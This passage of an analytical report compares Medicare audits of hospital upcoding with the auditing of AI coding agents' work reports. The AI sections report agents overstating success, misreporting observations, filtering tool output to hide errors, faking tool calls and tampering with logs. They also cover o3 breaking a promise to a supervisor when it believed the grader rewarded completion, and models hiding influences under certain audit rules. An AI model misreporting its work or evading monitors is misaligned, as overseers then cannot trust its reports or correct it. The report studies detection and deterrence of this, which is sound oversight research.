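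Medicare has not recovered any of this money. The Inspector General can only recommend a refund, and CMS decides whether to collect it. A CMS rule limited extrapolation in audits of private plans to payments from 2018 onward. The Louisiana audit covered 2017 and 2018 and estimated overpayments of at least $10.5 million, but because of the rule, the Inspector General asked for only $5.5 million back. A court later struck down the rule, and WilmerHale's *OIG Audit of Humana Medicare Advantage Contract Underscores Continued Scrutiny* (2025) describes continuing litigation over CMS's power to extrapolate. For another Humana plan, the Inspector General recommended a refund of $6.8 million, which it still listed as outstanding in 2026.

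### Who writes the chart

The hospital writes both the claim and the chart, so audits and re-coding studies will both miss a false diagnosis that a doctor has put in the chart. A payer that relies on charts gives hospitals a reason to write charts that better support their claims, which may or may not make the charts more accurate.

Records are better evidence when they come from someone with no stake in the claim. In the stroke audit, the Inspector General tested what a doctor had written by checking whether matching hospital records were missing. It has run a similar check on diagnoses that private plans collect by visiting members at home or searching old charts. Fierce Healthcare's *Medicare Advantage plans received billions from Medicare for home visits* reports an estimated $7.5 billion in payments for diagnoses that appeared in no other record of a service. According to CBS News, $4.2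 billion was linked to home visits, and some of those patients may not have been treated for serious illnesses.

A diagnosis that appears only once is suspicious but not necessarily false. A nurse visiting a patient at home may be the first to notice a disease, and the patient may not see a doctor about it. The insurer's report would then be true, even though the insurer was paid for a disease that went untreated.

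### Who pays the auditor

A recovery auditor earns nothing from a chart that supports the claim, so it gains by resolving doubts against the hospital. It gains the most from the question that depends most on judgment, which is whether the patient needed to be in the hospital. With a 10 percent fee, the auditor earns $280 if it removes the sepsis diagnosis from the $9,800 stay, but $980 if it decides that the stay was unnecessary, because it can then demand the whole payment.

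The firm's fee is due only after appeals, so it earns nothing from a demand that the hospital overturns. This discourages weak demands only slightly. Once the firm has paid for the review, a demand for $9,800 with a 30 percent chance of surviving an appeal is still worth $294 to it on average, and sending the letter costs far less. The hospital might not appeal a wrong demand for $2,800 if the appeal would take $3,000 of staff time.

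Hospitals choose which demands to appeal, so the share of appeals they win is a poor measure of how often auditors are wrong. Suppose auditors issue 1,000 demands, and hospitals appeal the 200 they think they can win and win 120. The reversal rate is 60 percent, but hospitals have overturned only 12 percent of the demands. The 800 demands they did not appeal may include many more errors or very few.

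The 57 percent of reviews without a finding are some evidence that the fee did not lead auditors to see errors everywhere, but they don't show whether the findings in the 37 percent were right. A payer could check by giving a random sample of the same charts to reviewers who earn a fixed fee and don't know what the auditor decided, though a fixed fee gives reviewers less reason to search hard.

An auditor can also have a reason to find too few errors. UnitedHealth commissioned consultants to review diagnoses from its home visits. *External audit of UnitedHealth senior home visits finds most diagnoses supported* (Parduhn, 2026) reports the company's statement that records supported almost 97 percent of them. According to Becker's (*UnitedHealth*), the consultants at first could not confirm 17 diagnoses from the visit records. UnitedHealth then searched the patients' wider medical histories,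 and the consultants accepted 12 of the 17. Some of the 12 may well be correct, but a second search limited to unconfirmed diagnoses can raise but not lower the share counted as supported.

### Coding agents' reports and their logs

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) audited AI agents in much the same way in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They randomly sampled 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and obtained 435 reports of completed work, at most one per session. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the log of the agent's actions up to that point, and another verified the results.

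A claim counted as unfaithful if it contradicted the log or went beyond what the log established. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24 percent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. This category is wider than overclaiming because it includes wrong explanations of technical problems and unjustified statements that a program works, so the rate can't be compared directly with the one from OverclaimBench.

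For a random sample of this size, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points. A bigger uncertainty is how well the sessions represent other work. The developers in SWE-chat work on public projects and agreed to have their sessions logged, and the dataset may be missing sessions whose results they threw away. Yang and colleagues present the figure only as a description of their sample.

To find out what agents get wrong, the researchers classified 339 claims from a separate set of cases in which a user had challenged an agent's report and the agent had admitted the problem. Some claims fell into more than one group.

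| Problem | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | The agent changed one form and reported that all changes were in place, though other controls on the page still worked the old way |
| Misreported observation | 45 | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty explanation | 42 | 12.4% | The agent presented a guess about why audio was silent as an established fact |
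| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 28 | 8.3% | The agent called a new version healthy on the strength of a check on the old one |

Like other studies of user complaints, this one covers only problems that someone noticed. People notice a broken feature more easily than a faulty explanation, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of unnoticed problems than of reported ones.

Only 13 of the classified claims misstated whether or when the agent had taken an action, or what that action had changed. More often, the agent had done real work but concluded too much from it. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, sent the result to the wrong copy of the project and reported "Done". An auditor who checked only whether the tests had run would have approved that report.

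### An automated auditor

Checking reports by hand is slow, so Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to check them. The program is given a report and the log of the work that preceded it. It picks out the claims that can be checked against the log, looks for evidence on each, and gives a verdict with the relevant excerpts. Its instructions draw on the four groups of problems in the table. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

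They tested both on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. The counts below are calculated from the published rates and rounded.

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found, of about 480 | 420 | 290 |
| Sound claims wrongly flagged, of about 1,870 | 40 | 80 |

FaithDetector's headline score is a macro-F1 of 93.06 percent. An F1 score combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of unfaithful claims that the detector finds):

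F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The detector's F1 for unfaithful claims is 88.91 percent, with a precision of 90.93 percent and a recall of 86.98 percent. Its F1 for sound claims, which are easier to recognize, is 97.21 percent. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, so it somewhat overstates how well the detector catches unfaithful claims. The simple request scored 80.42 percent.

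These scores measure agreement with the researchers' own labels, and the researchers warn that their labels and the detector may share errors. They also left out claims they could not settle, which are probably the hardest. Some disagreements are over how strict to be. In one case, an agent reported that installing a package had created a file. The log showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the installation, which normally creates it, had succeeded. The researchers accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. Medicare's auditors and hospitals have similar arguments about how much documentation a diagnosis needs.

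### What a log can and cannot prove

A log kept by the surrounding software is better evidence than a hospital chart because the agent doesn't write it. The software records each command and its output as they happen, so an agent without permission to edit the log can't add a test run afterwards or leave out one that failed. If the log is complete and contains no command that runs the tests, the agent did not run them, whereas a doctor may have talked with a patient without noting it in the chart.

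But the agent still influences what the log contains, because it chooses the commands. In one of Yang's cases, an agent ran a tool that checks code for errors and filtered out everything except the summary line, which showed that the tool had checked 236 files. The agent reported "All clean". The log was accurate, but the filter would have removed any error messages, and a later check found an error. An agent that writes its own tests has similar influence because it can write tests that are easy to pass.

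The log is also only as reliable as the tools whose results it records. Yang and colleagues cite a system in which a language model imitated the tools an agent would use. The model learned to add assurances of success to the imitated results, and an AI judge gave it higher scores even though its imitations were no more accurate. A log of such results is more like a hospital chart than an independent record.

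A log can leave other questions open even when the tools report accurately. It shows that the agent opened a file but not whether it examined the contents, as with the faulty proofs in OverclaimBench. It may also lack the code, images or running program that a claim refers to. Yang and colleagues could not classify 56 of the 395 challenged claims they collected because the records did not establish the state of the work.

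The three questions an auditor asks about a hospital stay also apply to an agent's work, and the log is more useful for some than for others. It is most useful for checking whether the agent did the work. It often shows whether the results support the agent's conclusion, but someone has to interpret them. It seldom shows whether the work was needed, such as whether a user who asked for a small repair wanted the agent to rewrite the whole program.

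### Signs of a false report inside the model

An auditor of AI agents can sometimes use evidence that no hospital can supply, namely the long list of numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it processes text. Researchers can test whether those numbers differ between honest and false reports.

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, checked the claims of three small open-weight models against the record. They reused the impossible tasks of Guo and colleagues, in which a tool is broken or a file is missing, and added similar tasks that the agent could finish. In 940 of the 3,210 usable runs, the final report implied success although the agent had not completed the task as required.

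The researchers then trained a probe, a simple formula that turns the model's internal numbers into a risk score. For each run they joined the numbers from the first step, the last few steps before the report, and the report itself into one list, *z*. The probe calculates

risk = σ(*w* · *z* + *b*)

where *w* is a list of weights and *b* a constant, both learned from labeled runs, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

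Xu and colleagues compared the probe with two AI judges, which read the final answer alone, with the last 30 percent of the log, or with the full log. The table gives the probability that each method assigns a higher risk to a random false report than to a random honest one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

| Model that acted as the agent | Probe | Best result from a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.923 | 0.844 |
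| Qwen3-8B | 0.909 | 0.825 |
| Gemma3-12B-it | 0.934 | 0.838 |

The probe outperformed the judges in all three cases, but the judges were DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, which are much weaker than the model behind FaithDetector. A stronger judge might do as well as the probe. The data may also have given the probe an advantage, because every false report came from a blocked task, while many honest reports came from tasks that worked. A probe could therefore score well partly by detecting that the agent was stuck, not that it was about to hide this. A comparison limited to blocked tasks would rule out this explanation.

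The probe can also run while the agent is working. When the probe's risk estimate passed 0.5, the software sent the agent a request to check whether its evidence supported its claims. Across two models and three sets of instructions, this lowered the average share of false reports by 40.6 percentage points, from about 57 to 16 percent. It helped even when the instructions already called for honesty, lowering the rate for Qwen3-8B from 33.1 to 9.8 percent. Agents in the comparison runs never received such a request, so some of the improvement may come from the request itself rather than the probe's timing.

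Using a probe requires access to the model's internal numbers. Developers have this access for their own models, and anyone can get it for an open-weight model, but a customer who rents a proprietary model generally can't. The probe also gives only one score for the whole run, so someone still has to check the log to find which claim in the report is false.

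## Audit rates, penalties and deterrence

An audit recovers money from a hospital caught upcoding, and it may also deter other hospitals from submitting false claims. Deterrence depends on how much a hospital stands to lose, and a hospital that upcodes risks little from Medicare's recovery audits.

### When a false claim pays

Suppose a hospital gains *g* by adding a false complication to a claim. With probability *q* the payer catches it, takes back *g* and charges a fine *F*. On average the false claim earns the hospital

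(1 − *q*)*g* − *qF*

because a hospital that escapes keeps the gain, while one that is unlucky returns it and pays the fine. The false claim stops being profitable when

*F* ≥ *g*(1 − *q*)/*q*

For the $2,800 step from an ordinary to a major complication, the smallest fine that removes the profit is as follows.

| Chance of being caught | Fine as a multiple of the gain | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 24 | $67,200 |
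| 10% | 9 | $25,200 |
| 25% | 3 | $8,400 |
| 50% | 1 | $2,800 |

The first row uses the share of admissions that recovery auditors examined at the program's peak, but that share is only a rough guide to *q*. Auditors choose suspicious claims, so a false claim may be five times as likely as an average one to be audited, which would raise *q* to 20 percent. If auditors miss half of the false claims they examine, because a doctor wrote the diagnosis into the chart, *q* falls to 10 percent.

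Recovery auditors charge no fine; as Shi notes, they only correct the payment, though they can refer suspected fraud to CMS or law enforcement. With *F* at zero, a false claim earns an average of (1 − *q*)*g*, which is positive unless the payer catches every one. A hospital caught half the time keeps an average of $1,400 per false complication. Repayment alone gives hospitals no financial reason to stop, though appeals, staff time and embarrassment may discourage some.

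The economists Naegelen and Mougeot showed in 2019 that, without audits, no payment system that gives severely ill patients more intensive treatment can deter upcoding. With audits, a payer can split a category by severity if enough of the patients are mildly ill. MedPAC's remedy for case selection, making the categories finer, therefore depends on audits.

### Why repayment can deter an unnecessary stay

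A hospital loses more when the auditor decides that the patient did not need to be there. The auditor then demands the whole payment back, and the hospital has already paid for the care.

Shi's *MVPF Appendix to Monitoring For Waste* (2024) reports that the hospitals she studied received an average of $5,640 for an inpatient stay in 2010, and cites a MedPAC estimate that Medicare paid about 1.55 times what a one-day stay cost the hospital. A rough calculation from these figures puts the hospital's cost at $3,640 and its profit at $2,000. If an auditor takes back the payment, the hospital loses the $3,640, which works like a fine of 1.8 times the profit. Admitting the patient stops being profitable on average once the chance of losing the payment reaches about 35 percent.

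Instead of sending the patient home, the hospital can usually keep her in a bed "under observation" and bill the time as outpatient care, for which Medicare paid these hospitals about $1,670. If observation is as profitable relative to its cost as admission is, it earns the hospital about $590, and a lower chance of an audit, 25 percent, is enough to make admission the less profitable choice on average.

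A hospital could recover some of the loss by billing a rejected stay again as outpatient care. Before 2013, Medicare generally allowed this only for a short list of services, such as tests. Its later rules cover most of the care, but the hospital has to submit the new bill within a year of treating the patient. Auditors could go back three years, so a hospital often learned of the rejection after the deadline had passed.

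A threshold of 25 percent is still far above the 4 percent of admissions that auditors examined, so it is puzzling that the audits had any effect. Shi's model suggests an explanation. A hospital sees an imperfect sign of how much each patient would benefit from a bed and admits everyone above some cutoff. It gains a lot from most of these admissions but almost nothing from those just above the cutoff, so even a small added risk can lead it not to admit those patients. Auditors are also most likely to reject these patients' stays.

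### Hospitals on either side of an audit border

Auditors go where they expect to find errors, so comparing heavily audited hospitals with lightly audited ones would be misleading. Shi instead compared hospitals across the borders between the four auditing firms' territories, because some firms audited far more than others. In 2011, one firm audited 1.44 percent of admissions at an Oklahoma hospital, while another audited an average of 5.42 percent at Kansas hospitals within a hundred miles of it.

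She compared hospitals near these borders with their neighbors on the other side, before and after the program expanded in 2011. A hospital with bad records might still attract more audits than its neighbors, so she predicted each hospital's audit rate from the rate at other hospitals in its state.

Admissions had followed similar trends on both sides until 2011. After that, each additional percentage point in a hospital's 2011 audit rate reduced its Medicare admissions by 1.1 percent in the first year and by about 2 percent in the next two. A point was a large change, equal to 46 percent of the average rate. Stays of up to two days fell by 4.6 percent by 2012, while longer stays hardly changed. This makes the audits a convincing cause, because Medicare was worried about short stays.

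The table gives Shi's estimates of the effect of one extra point on an average border hospital by 2015. It shows two versions because in 2014 Medicare offered to return part of the money it had reclaimed if hospitals dropped their appeals.

| | Medicare returned 68% of reclaimed money | Medicare kept all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the audits to Medicare | $88,000 | $88,000 |
| Reclaimed money that Medicare kept | $232,000 | $721,000 |
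| Total savings, including deterred stays | $2.08 million | $2.57 million |
| Savings per dollar spent on audits | $24 | $29 |
| Share of savings from deterrence | 89% | 72% |
| Hospitals' compliance costs per $1,000 saved | $218 | $178 |

Most of the savings came from hospital stays that the audits deterred, and Medicare's own evaluations of the program had left those savings out. Deterrence also affects whether the program was worth its cost to hospitals. According to the appendix, hospitals had given up about $1.50 by 2013 for each dollar the government gained. They would have given up about $8 if the audits had only reclaimed money.

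Hospitals' administrative costs rose by 1.5 percent in 2011 for each extra percentage point in the audit rate. The increase lasted only about a year, which suggests that hospitals mostly made one-time investments. One was software that checks a patient's record against the payer's rules while the doctor is deciding whether to admit the patient. Each extra point in the audit rate made hospitals 2.2 percentage points more likely to install or upgrade this software in 2012.

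Admissions did not recover when Medicare cut back the audits in 2014 and 2015. Hospitals knew that the pause was temporary and that auditors could later reopen claims from that period, so they still faced the threat of an audit. The episode therefore does not show that a payer can audit hard for a few years and then stop.

The estimate of $24 saved per dollar spent may be somewhat high, because Medicare still pays for patients whom hospitals place under observation instead of admitting. If this happened to every deterred patient, Medicare would have saved about $17 per dollar. However, the estimated savings rose slightly when Shi included outpatient payments, so this correction may not be needed. Her national total of $9.28 billion for 2011 to 2015 is less certain, since it assumes that other hospitals responded like the border hospitals, which were smaller and more rural than average.

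These audits mainly checked whether patients had needed to stay, not whether their codes were right. The results are strong evidence that audits without fines can deter unnecessary stays, but weak evidence about upcoding. A rejected claim for an unnecessary stay costs the hospital more than it had gained, while a rejected upcoded claim costs it no more than it had gained.

### Patients who arrived around midnight

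Reducing admissions is an improvement only if the patients did not need to be admitted. Shi tested this using the Two Midnights rule. Patients who arrive just after midnight are less likely to qualify for the rule's protection from audits than those who arrive just before, so admitting them is riskier for the hospital.

Shi compared patients who reached Florida emergency departments in the three hours before midnight with those who arrived in the three hours after. Once the rule took effect, the later arrivals became 0.7 percentage points less likely to be admitted (a 1.7 percent fall) and 0.7 points more likely to be kept under observation (a 14 percent rise). The share sent home did not change. For these patients, the threat of an audit changed how the hospital classified the visit more than whether they spent time in a hospital bed.

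The later arrivals were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days. Nearly all of the drop in admissions was among patients of middling severity, because hospitals still admitted the sickest and had never admitted the healthiest. In one of these middle groups, admissions fell by a quarter without a rise in return visits.

Return visits are a limited measure of harm because they miss patients who die at home. Shi found no extra deaths in national Medicare data, but she treats that result as only suggestive because emergency visits are hard to identify in those data.

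### Triple damages and informants

Under the False Claims Act, the government can collect three times its loss from a hospital that knowingly upcodes, plus a penalty for each false claim that ranged from $14,308 to $28,619 in 2025. For a single claim upcoded by $2,800, the total is at least $22,708. The hospital would have had to repay $2,800 of that anyway, and the rest is about seven times its gain. Upcoding stops being profitable once the hospital has about a 12 percent chance of having to pay the total.

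That is a big improvement on repayment alone, but 12 percent is hard to reach. The government has to prove that the hospital acted knowingly, and many cases settle for less than the maximum.

Informants can raise the chance that a hospital is caught upcoding. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep between 15 and 30 percent of what the suit recovers. An employee may know things that no chart contains. For example, the medical resident whom coding staff asked to write "septicemia" could have told investigators why the word was in the chart.

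Shi cites an estimate by the economist Jetson Leder-Luis that whistleblower suits prevented about $7 of spending for every $1 in settlements. In her own study, the audits prevented between $2.60 and $8 of spending for each dollar that Medicare reclaimed and kept, so by this measure the two methods may be similarly effective at deterring spending. But suits that reach a settlement probably concern unusually blatant practices, and stopping those saves more than stopping average ones.

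In other studies, spending dropped almost immediately when the government moved against fraud, but in Shi's study admissions took about two years to fall fully. She takes this as a sign that hospitals had made some of the unnecessary admissions by mistake. A hospital can stop cheating at once, but it needs time to learn to judge better which patients need a bed.

Large fines also affect honest hospitals when auditors make mistakes. Suppose a true diagnosis has thin evidence in the chart, and an auditor would reject it half the time. With a 4 percent audit rate and the $67,200 fine from the table, reporting it costs the hospital an average of

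0.04 × 0.5 × ($67,200 + $2,800) = $1,400

This is half of what the diagnosis pays. If documenting it takes more than $1,400 of staff time, the hospital will leave it off the claim, which will make the claim less accurate.

### Whether the payer will keep auditing

So far we have treated *q* as fixed, but the payer chooses it and pays for the audits. If auditing a claim costs $200 and recovers $2,800 when the claim is false, audits pay for themselves only when more than 7 percent of the audited claims are false. If the threat of audits made every hospital honest, the audits would recover nothing and the payer would be tempted to stop. Hospitals that expect the audits to stop have little reason to be honest.

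A payer can avoid this trap if it can commit to audits that lose money. *Upcoding and Optimal Auditing in Health Care* (Kuhn and Siciliani, 2008) compares payers that can make this commitment with payers that cannot. In their model, a provider can attract more patients by improving its quality, or it can inflate the activity it reports. If the price is fixed and reported activity is the sum of quality and manipulation, the payer audits more often when it can commit.

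A later paper, *Manipulation and auditing of public sector contracts* (Kuhn and Siciliani, 2013), describes a less obvious cost of a payer's inability to commit to an audit policy. The payer audits more when a provider reports more activity, so the provider can reduce auditing by reporting less, which it does by lowering both its manipulation and the quality of its service. The payer can counter this by raising the price, or it can commit itself to little auditing by lowering the price. Both papers' conclusions come from models and do not depend on how often real payers abandon their audits.

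Medicare makes the problem worse by paying its recovery auditors a share of the money they reclaim but nothing for the stays they deter. By Shi's main estimate, deterred stays produced nine-tenths of the savings. A firm that made every hospital in its region honest would earn nothing. A payer that wants deterrence has to fix the number of audits in advance or pay for each audit regardless of the result. Medicare can pay for audits that are not expected to make money, since it reviews a random sample of claims to measure its error rate.

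### Audit rates that rise with the claim

An auditor can save effort by using the reported severity level to choose which claims to audit. No hospital upcodes into the lowest level, so auditors don't need to check those claims for upcoding.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, work out how the audit rate should vary with what people report. They have in mind cases such as applicants for benefits who understate their savings, but the reasoning also fits hospitals. The payer chooses a value *u* that any false report should be worth, and audits each category at the rate

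audit rate = (payment − *u*) / penalty

With the three severity levels used earlier, a hospital earns $4,900 by reporting a mild patient truthfully, so the payer sets *u* at $4,900.

| Reported complication | Payment | Audit rate if the penalty equals the payment | Audit rate if it is twice the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4,900 | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary | $7,000 | 30% | 15% |
| Major | $9,800 | 50% | 25% |

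At these rates, a hospital expects to gain the same from a false report as from a true one, and slightly higher rates make honest reporting the better choice. Doubling the penalty halves the number of audits the payer needs. Das and colleagues also find that the payer should tolerate misreporting when the audits needed to end it would cost more than they are worth.

The model assumes that the payer keeps to its announced rates, that an audit always exposes a false report, and that the penalty is at least the full payment. Medicare's recovery audits don't meet the last condition for upcoding. A hospital that falsely reports a major complication repays $2,800 of the $9,800 it received, so the audit rates in the table would not deter it.

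Das and colleagues also found that, under their assumptions, a payer does no better by waiting to see the overall mix of reports before setting its rates. They assume, among other things, that payments rise at least as steeply as penalties from one category to the next and that no single reporter is large enough to affect the mix. A national hospital chain might be large enough to do so.

Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, reach a similar rule from a different question. In their example, students take an exam at home and report their own scores, and the teacher can retest only some of them. Meir and colleagues require that honesty be each student's best choice whatever the others do, and that no honest student receive less than she earned.

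Their solution has a cutoff. If it is 60 points, everyone who reports 60 or less receives 60 without a check. A student who reports a higher score *r* faces a retest with probability

(*r* − 60)/*r*

and receives zero if she lied. For a report of 90, the probability is one-third. A liar who reports 90 therefore expects two-thirds of 90, or 60 points, which she could have had without lying.

Under this rule, weak students get points they did not earn. A higher cutoff means fewer retests but more unearned points, and Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule meeting their requirements can improve on both. When they applied the rule to the distribution of SAT scores, the teacher had to retest only 20 percent of students to keep unearned points below an average of 5 percent of the grade. Harsher penalties again reduce the need for retests. If a liar can receive −100 points, a report of 90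 needs a retest only 16 percent of the time.

All of this assumes that a retest reveals the student's true ability. If luck affects the result, an honest student can do worse than she reported, and a rule that punishes every mismatch will punish her too. For this case, Meir and colleagues offer other rules that are fair to honest students only on average. These rules require more retests, more generous grades or both, and nobody has shown that they are the best available. Hospital audits are more like retests affected by luck, because two reviewers can disagree about the same chart.

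### How a reporter can avoid scrutiny

Under both of these rules, a reporter can avoid an audit by filing a low report, but then earns less. The danger comes when a reporter can avoid an audit without earning less.

The Two Midnights rule created such an opening. A hospital could keep a patient for a few extra hours, or record that she had arrived at 11:55 p.m. when she came at 12:05. Shi found no sign of either. The share of patients recorded as arriving in the hour before midnight did not rise. If hospitals had been prolonging the stays of later arrivals, those patients would be expected to have more charges, diagnoses or procedures, but they did not. Staff record the arrival time as soon as the patient walks in, before anyone knows how long she will stay, which may explain why hospitals did not misreport it. Shi could not directly observe the length of the whole visit, so some hospitals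 may still have prolonged a few stays.

An AI agent can avoid detection more easily, because it can simply say less. If a developer checks only the claims in the final report, an agent can avoid the check by not mentioning how many files it read. In OverclaimBench, Grok-4.6 left 54 reviews incomplete without mentioning the gaps, and such a check would have passed all of them. There is no evidence, however, that Grok-4.6 was avoiding scrutiny.

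*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) studies this problem in language models that answer a question and then rate, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the question influenced their answer. A tester can check a rating by changing that part several times and counting how often the answer changes. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to say which of two job applicants was good at math. It rated the applicants' identities at zero, but its answer changed when the tester altered them.

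Each check takes several further runs of the model, so the tester can afford only some of them. It seems sensible to check the parts that the model rated as important. But suppose the model loses points on each part the tester checks, according to the squared difference between its rating *p* and the measured influence. If the true influence is Δ and the tester makes *n* changes, the expected loss from a check is

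(*p* − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/*n*

The second term is measurement noise, which makes even a truthful model lose some points. A model that rates everything at zero is never checked and loses no points.

Zhang and colleagues propose an audit floor, a share of the checks that the tester assigns without looking at the ratings. In one example, a question has two parts, each of which changes the answer half the time, and the tester can check one part with three changes. A truthful model loses 0.083 points on average. With a floor of α, a model that reports zeros is checked with probability α and loses 0.333 points if checked, so honesty is better than reporting all zeros if α is above 25 percent. The floor can be lower when the checks are less noisy. If each part changes the answer 90 percent of the time, α needs to be only about 4 percent.

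To see what floor would work in practice, Zhang and colleagues used 4,000 records of real models' answers to calculate which ratings would earn the most points under each audit rule.

| How the tester chooses what to check | Truthful ratings in the most profitable report |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the ratings | 63.1% |
| In proportion, with a bonus for each rated part that is checked | 36.5% |
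| 10% regardless of the ratings, the rest in proportion | about 98% |
| Regardless of the ratings | 100% |

In the first row, the other 36.9 percent of ratings were falsely set to zero. The bonus was meant to discourage silence, but it rewarded overstating the influence of parts that had none. A tester who rewards an AI agent for every problem it mentions could expect similar exaggeration.

The 98 percent figure was calculated for an ideal reporter. Zhang and colleagues tested five Qwen and DeepSeek models, but only under other audit rules, none of which included the 10 percent floor. When a table listed the expected score for each possible report, the models nearly always hid their influences if checks depended on the ratings, and nearly always told the truth if they did not. When the models had only a description of the audit rule and had to work out the best report themselves, they chose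 the truthful one much less often. Over repeated rounds with feedback on their scores, they again hid more when checks depended on the ratings.

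## Where the comparison with AI agents holds and fails

The case for policing AI agents with a payer's methods consists of four premises and a conclusion:

1. The reward depends on a report by the party that knows more about the work.
2. The report responds to the reward.
3. Someone else can find out the truth, at some cost.
4. The reporter changes its behavior when misreports are caught and penalized.
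5. Methods that work on hospitals and doctors should therefore work on AI agents.

The evidence from hospitals is good for the first three premises. The hospital evidence for the fourth is stronger on unnecessary stays than on upcoding. Each premise holds for AI agents only under certain conditions.

### When the grader ignores the report

Developers often grade an agent on the work it produced. If a coding task comes with tests, the training process can run them and ignore the agent's claims of success. The report then doesn't affect the agent's reward, so the first premise is false for that task.

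*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) studied a case like this. Small language models had to combine four numbers to reach a target and were rewarded only for correct solutions. The starting model had already learned to admit failures. After training, the models still falsely claimed success on 9 to 28 percent of their failed answers, depending on the training run.

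Training can discourage an AI agent from admitting failure even if no grader reads the admission. Training scores each response as a whole, and admissions of failure appear only in responses that failed, so the words of the admission receive the same low score. When Feng and colleagues did not apply the score to those words in three pairs of runs, the rate of admissions rose by 19 percentage points on average. They don't think the evidence is strong enough to make this a general explanation.

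False reports can therefore appear even when nothing rewards them. But rewards that depend on reports are hard to avoid, because tests can't check everything. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) points out that a test can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right. A grader that rewards the verdict "this program is correct" is partly trusting the model, as users often do when they accept finished work.

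The first premise therefore holds for whatever the grader or user can't check. A developer can reduce how much goes unchecked by grading agents against records of what they did. Medicare is less able to do this because the hospital writes both the chart and the claim.

### Expected money and old habits

A hospital that adds a diagnosis to a claim expects to be paid more. An agent in everyday use may gain nothing from a false report, because its training is over and the user's approval doesn't change it. The false report may be a habit left over from rewards during training. In that case, changing the rewards for honesty would have no effect until the developer trained the model again.

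*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that resembles a price-change study. The researchers took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents implied that the automated grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

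Each copy then received a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. It could keep the promise or break it to complete the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behavior depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, whereas a fixed habit would have produced about the same rate in both columns. The early version's behavior depended much less on that belief. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

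Better absorption of the documents is an unlikely explanation for the late version's behavior. Højmark and colleagues tested this explanation using preferences that don't matter morally, such as single or double quotation marks in code, and attributed them to different authorities. As training went on, the model chose the grader's preference more often, but its choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

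The result supports the second premise for a model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, but a released model with safety training may respond less. The model also needs information about what the reward favors. The models Zhang and colleagues tested followed the payoffs much less closely when nobody stated them explicitly. Announcing a new audit rule may therefore affect a hospital more than an agent, because the hospital can hire someone to study the rule.

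When the reward does not depend on the report, chance can greatly affect how often a model admits failure. Feng and colleagues repeated the same training twenty times. The resulting models solved between 34 and 49 percent of the problems, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26 to 90 percent. Regrouping the arithmetic, which changes results only through rounding, moved that share between 19 and 85 percent. Smaller experiments with two other model families, Gemma and Phi, did not show such a large spread.

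This affects how researchers should test whether grading on final reports causes overclaiming. Training one model under each kind of grader would not be enough. In Feng's runs, the share of admitted failures had a standard deviation of 18.9 percentage points. With *n* models under each grader, the standard error of the difference is

18.9 × √(2/*n*)

With one model under each grader, the standard error of the difference is about 27 points. If the graders really made a 20-point difference, researchers would need at least eight models under each for the difference to reach two standard errors.

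### What it costs to check

Payers audit samples because a nurse or coder has to read each chart. An agent's work record is already on a computer, and another model can compare it with the final report. Suppose a developer runs an automated checker, such as the one that Yang and colleagues built, on every report, and it catches 87 percent of false claims. The fine needed to make a false claim unprofitable is then only

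(1 − 0.87)/0.87 = 0.15 times the gain

If the chance of being caught were 4 percent, it would be 24 times the gain. Methods for choosing which claims to audit therefore matter less for agents when an auditor is checking whether the agent did what it reported.

Checking before the agent delivers its report can also save time. In the conversations Yang and colleagues studied, dealing with a claim the user had challenged took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 more minutes of recorded agent time.

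Judging whether the work was good can still be expensive. The log can show that the agent opened a contract, but a lawyer may have to read the contract to learn whether the agent missed a dangerous clause. Suppose an automated log check costs 10 cents and a lawyer's review costs $100. For 10,000 runs, checking every log would cost $1,000, while having a lawyer review every run would cost $1 million. The developer could check all the logs and have the lawyer review 200 random runs for $20,000. Sampling and extrapolation therefore remain useful for the lawyer's review.

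Either check can fail if the agent can alter the record. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluator METR into the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. It found that agents that expected the scorer to read their logs tried ways of tampering with those logs, and that at least 96 of about 1,300 logs showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. The third premise therefore holds for agents only if the developer prevents them from altering the record.

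### Training in place of penalties

Hospital managers who fear an audit can change their behavior before anyone catches them, and in Shi's study most of the savings came from this deterrence. A language model has no money to lose, so a penalty must take another form. The developer can give false reports a lower reward in training, which makes similar reports rarer. The developer can also replace the model, or customers can switch to another.

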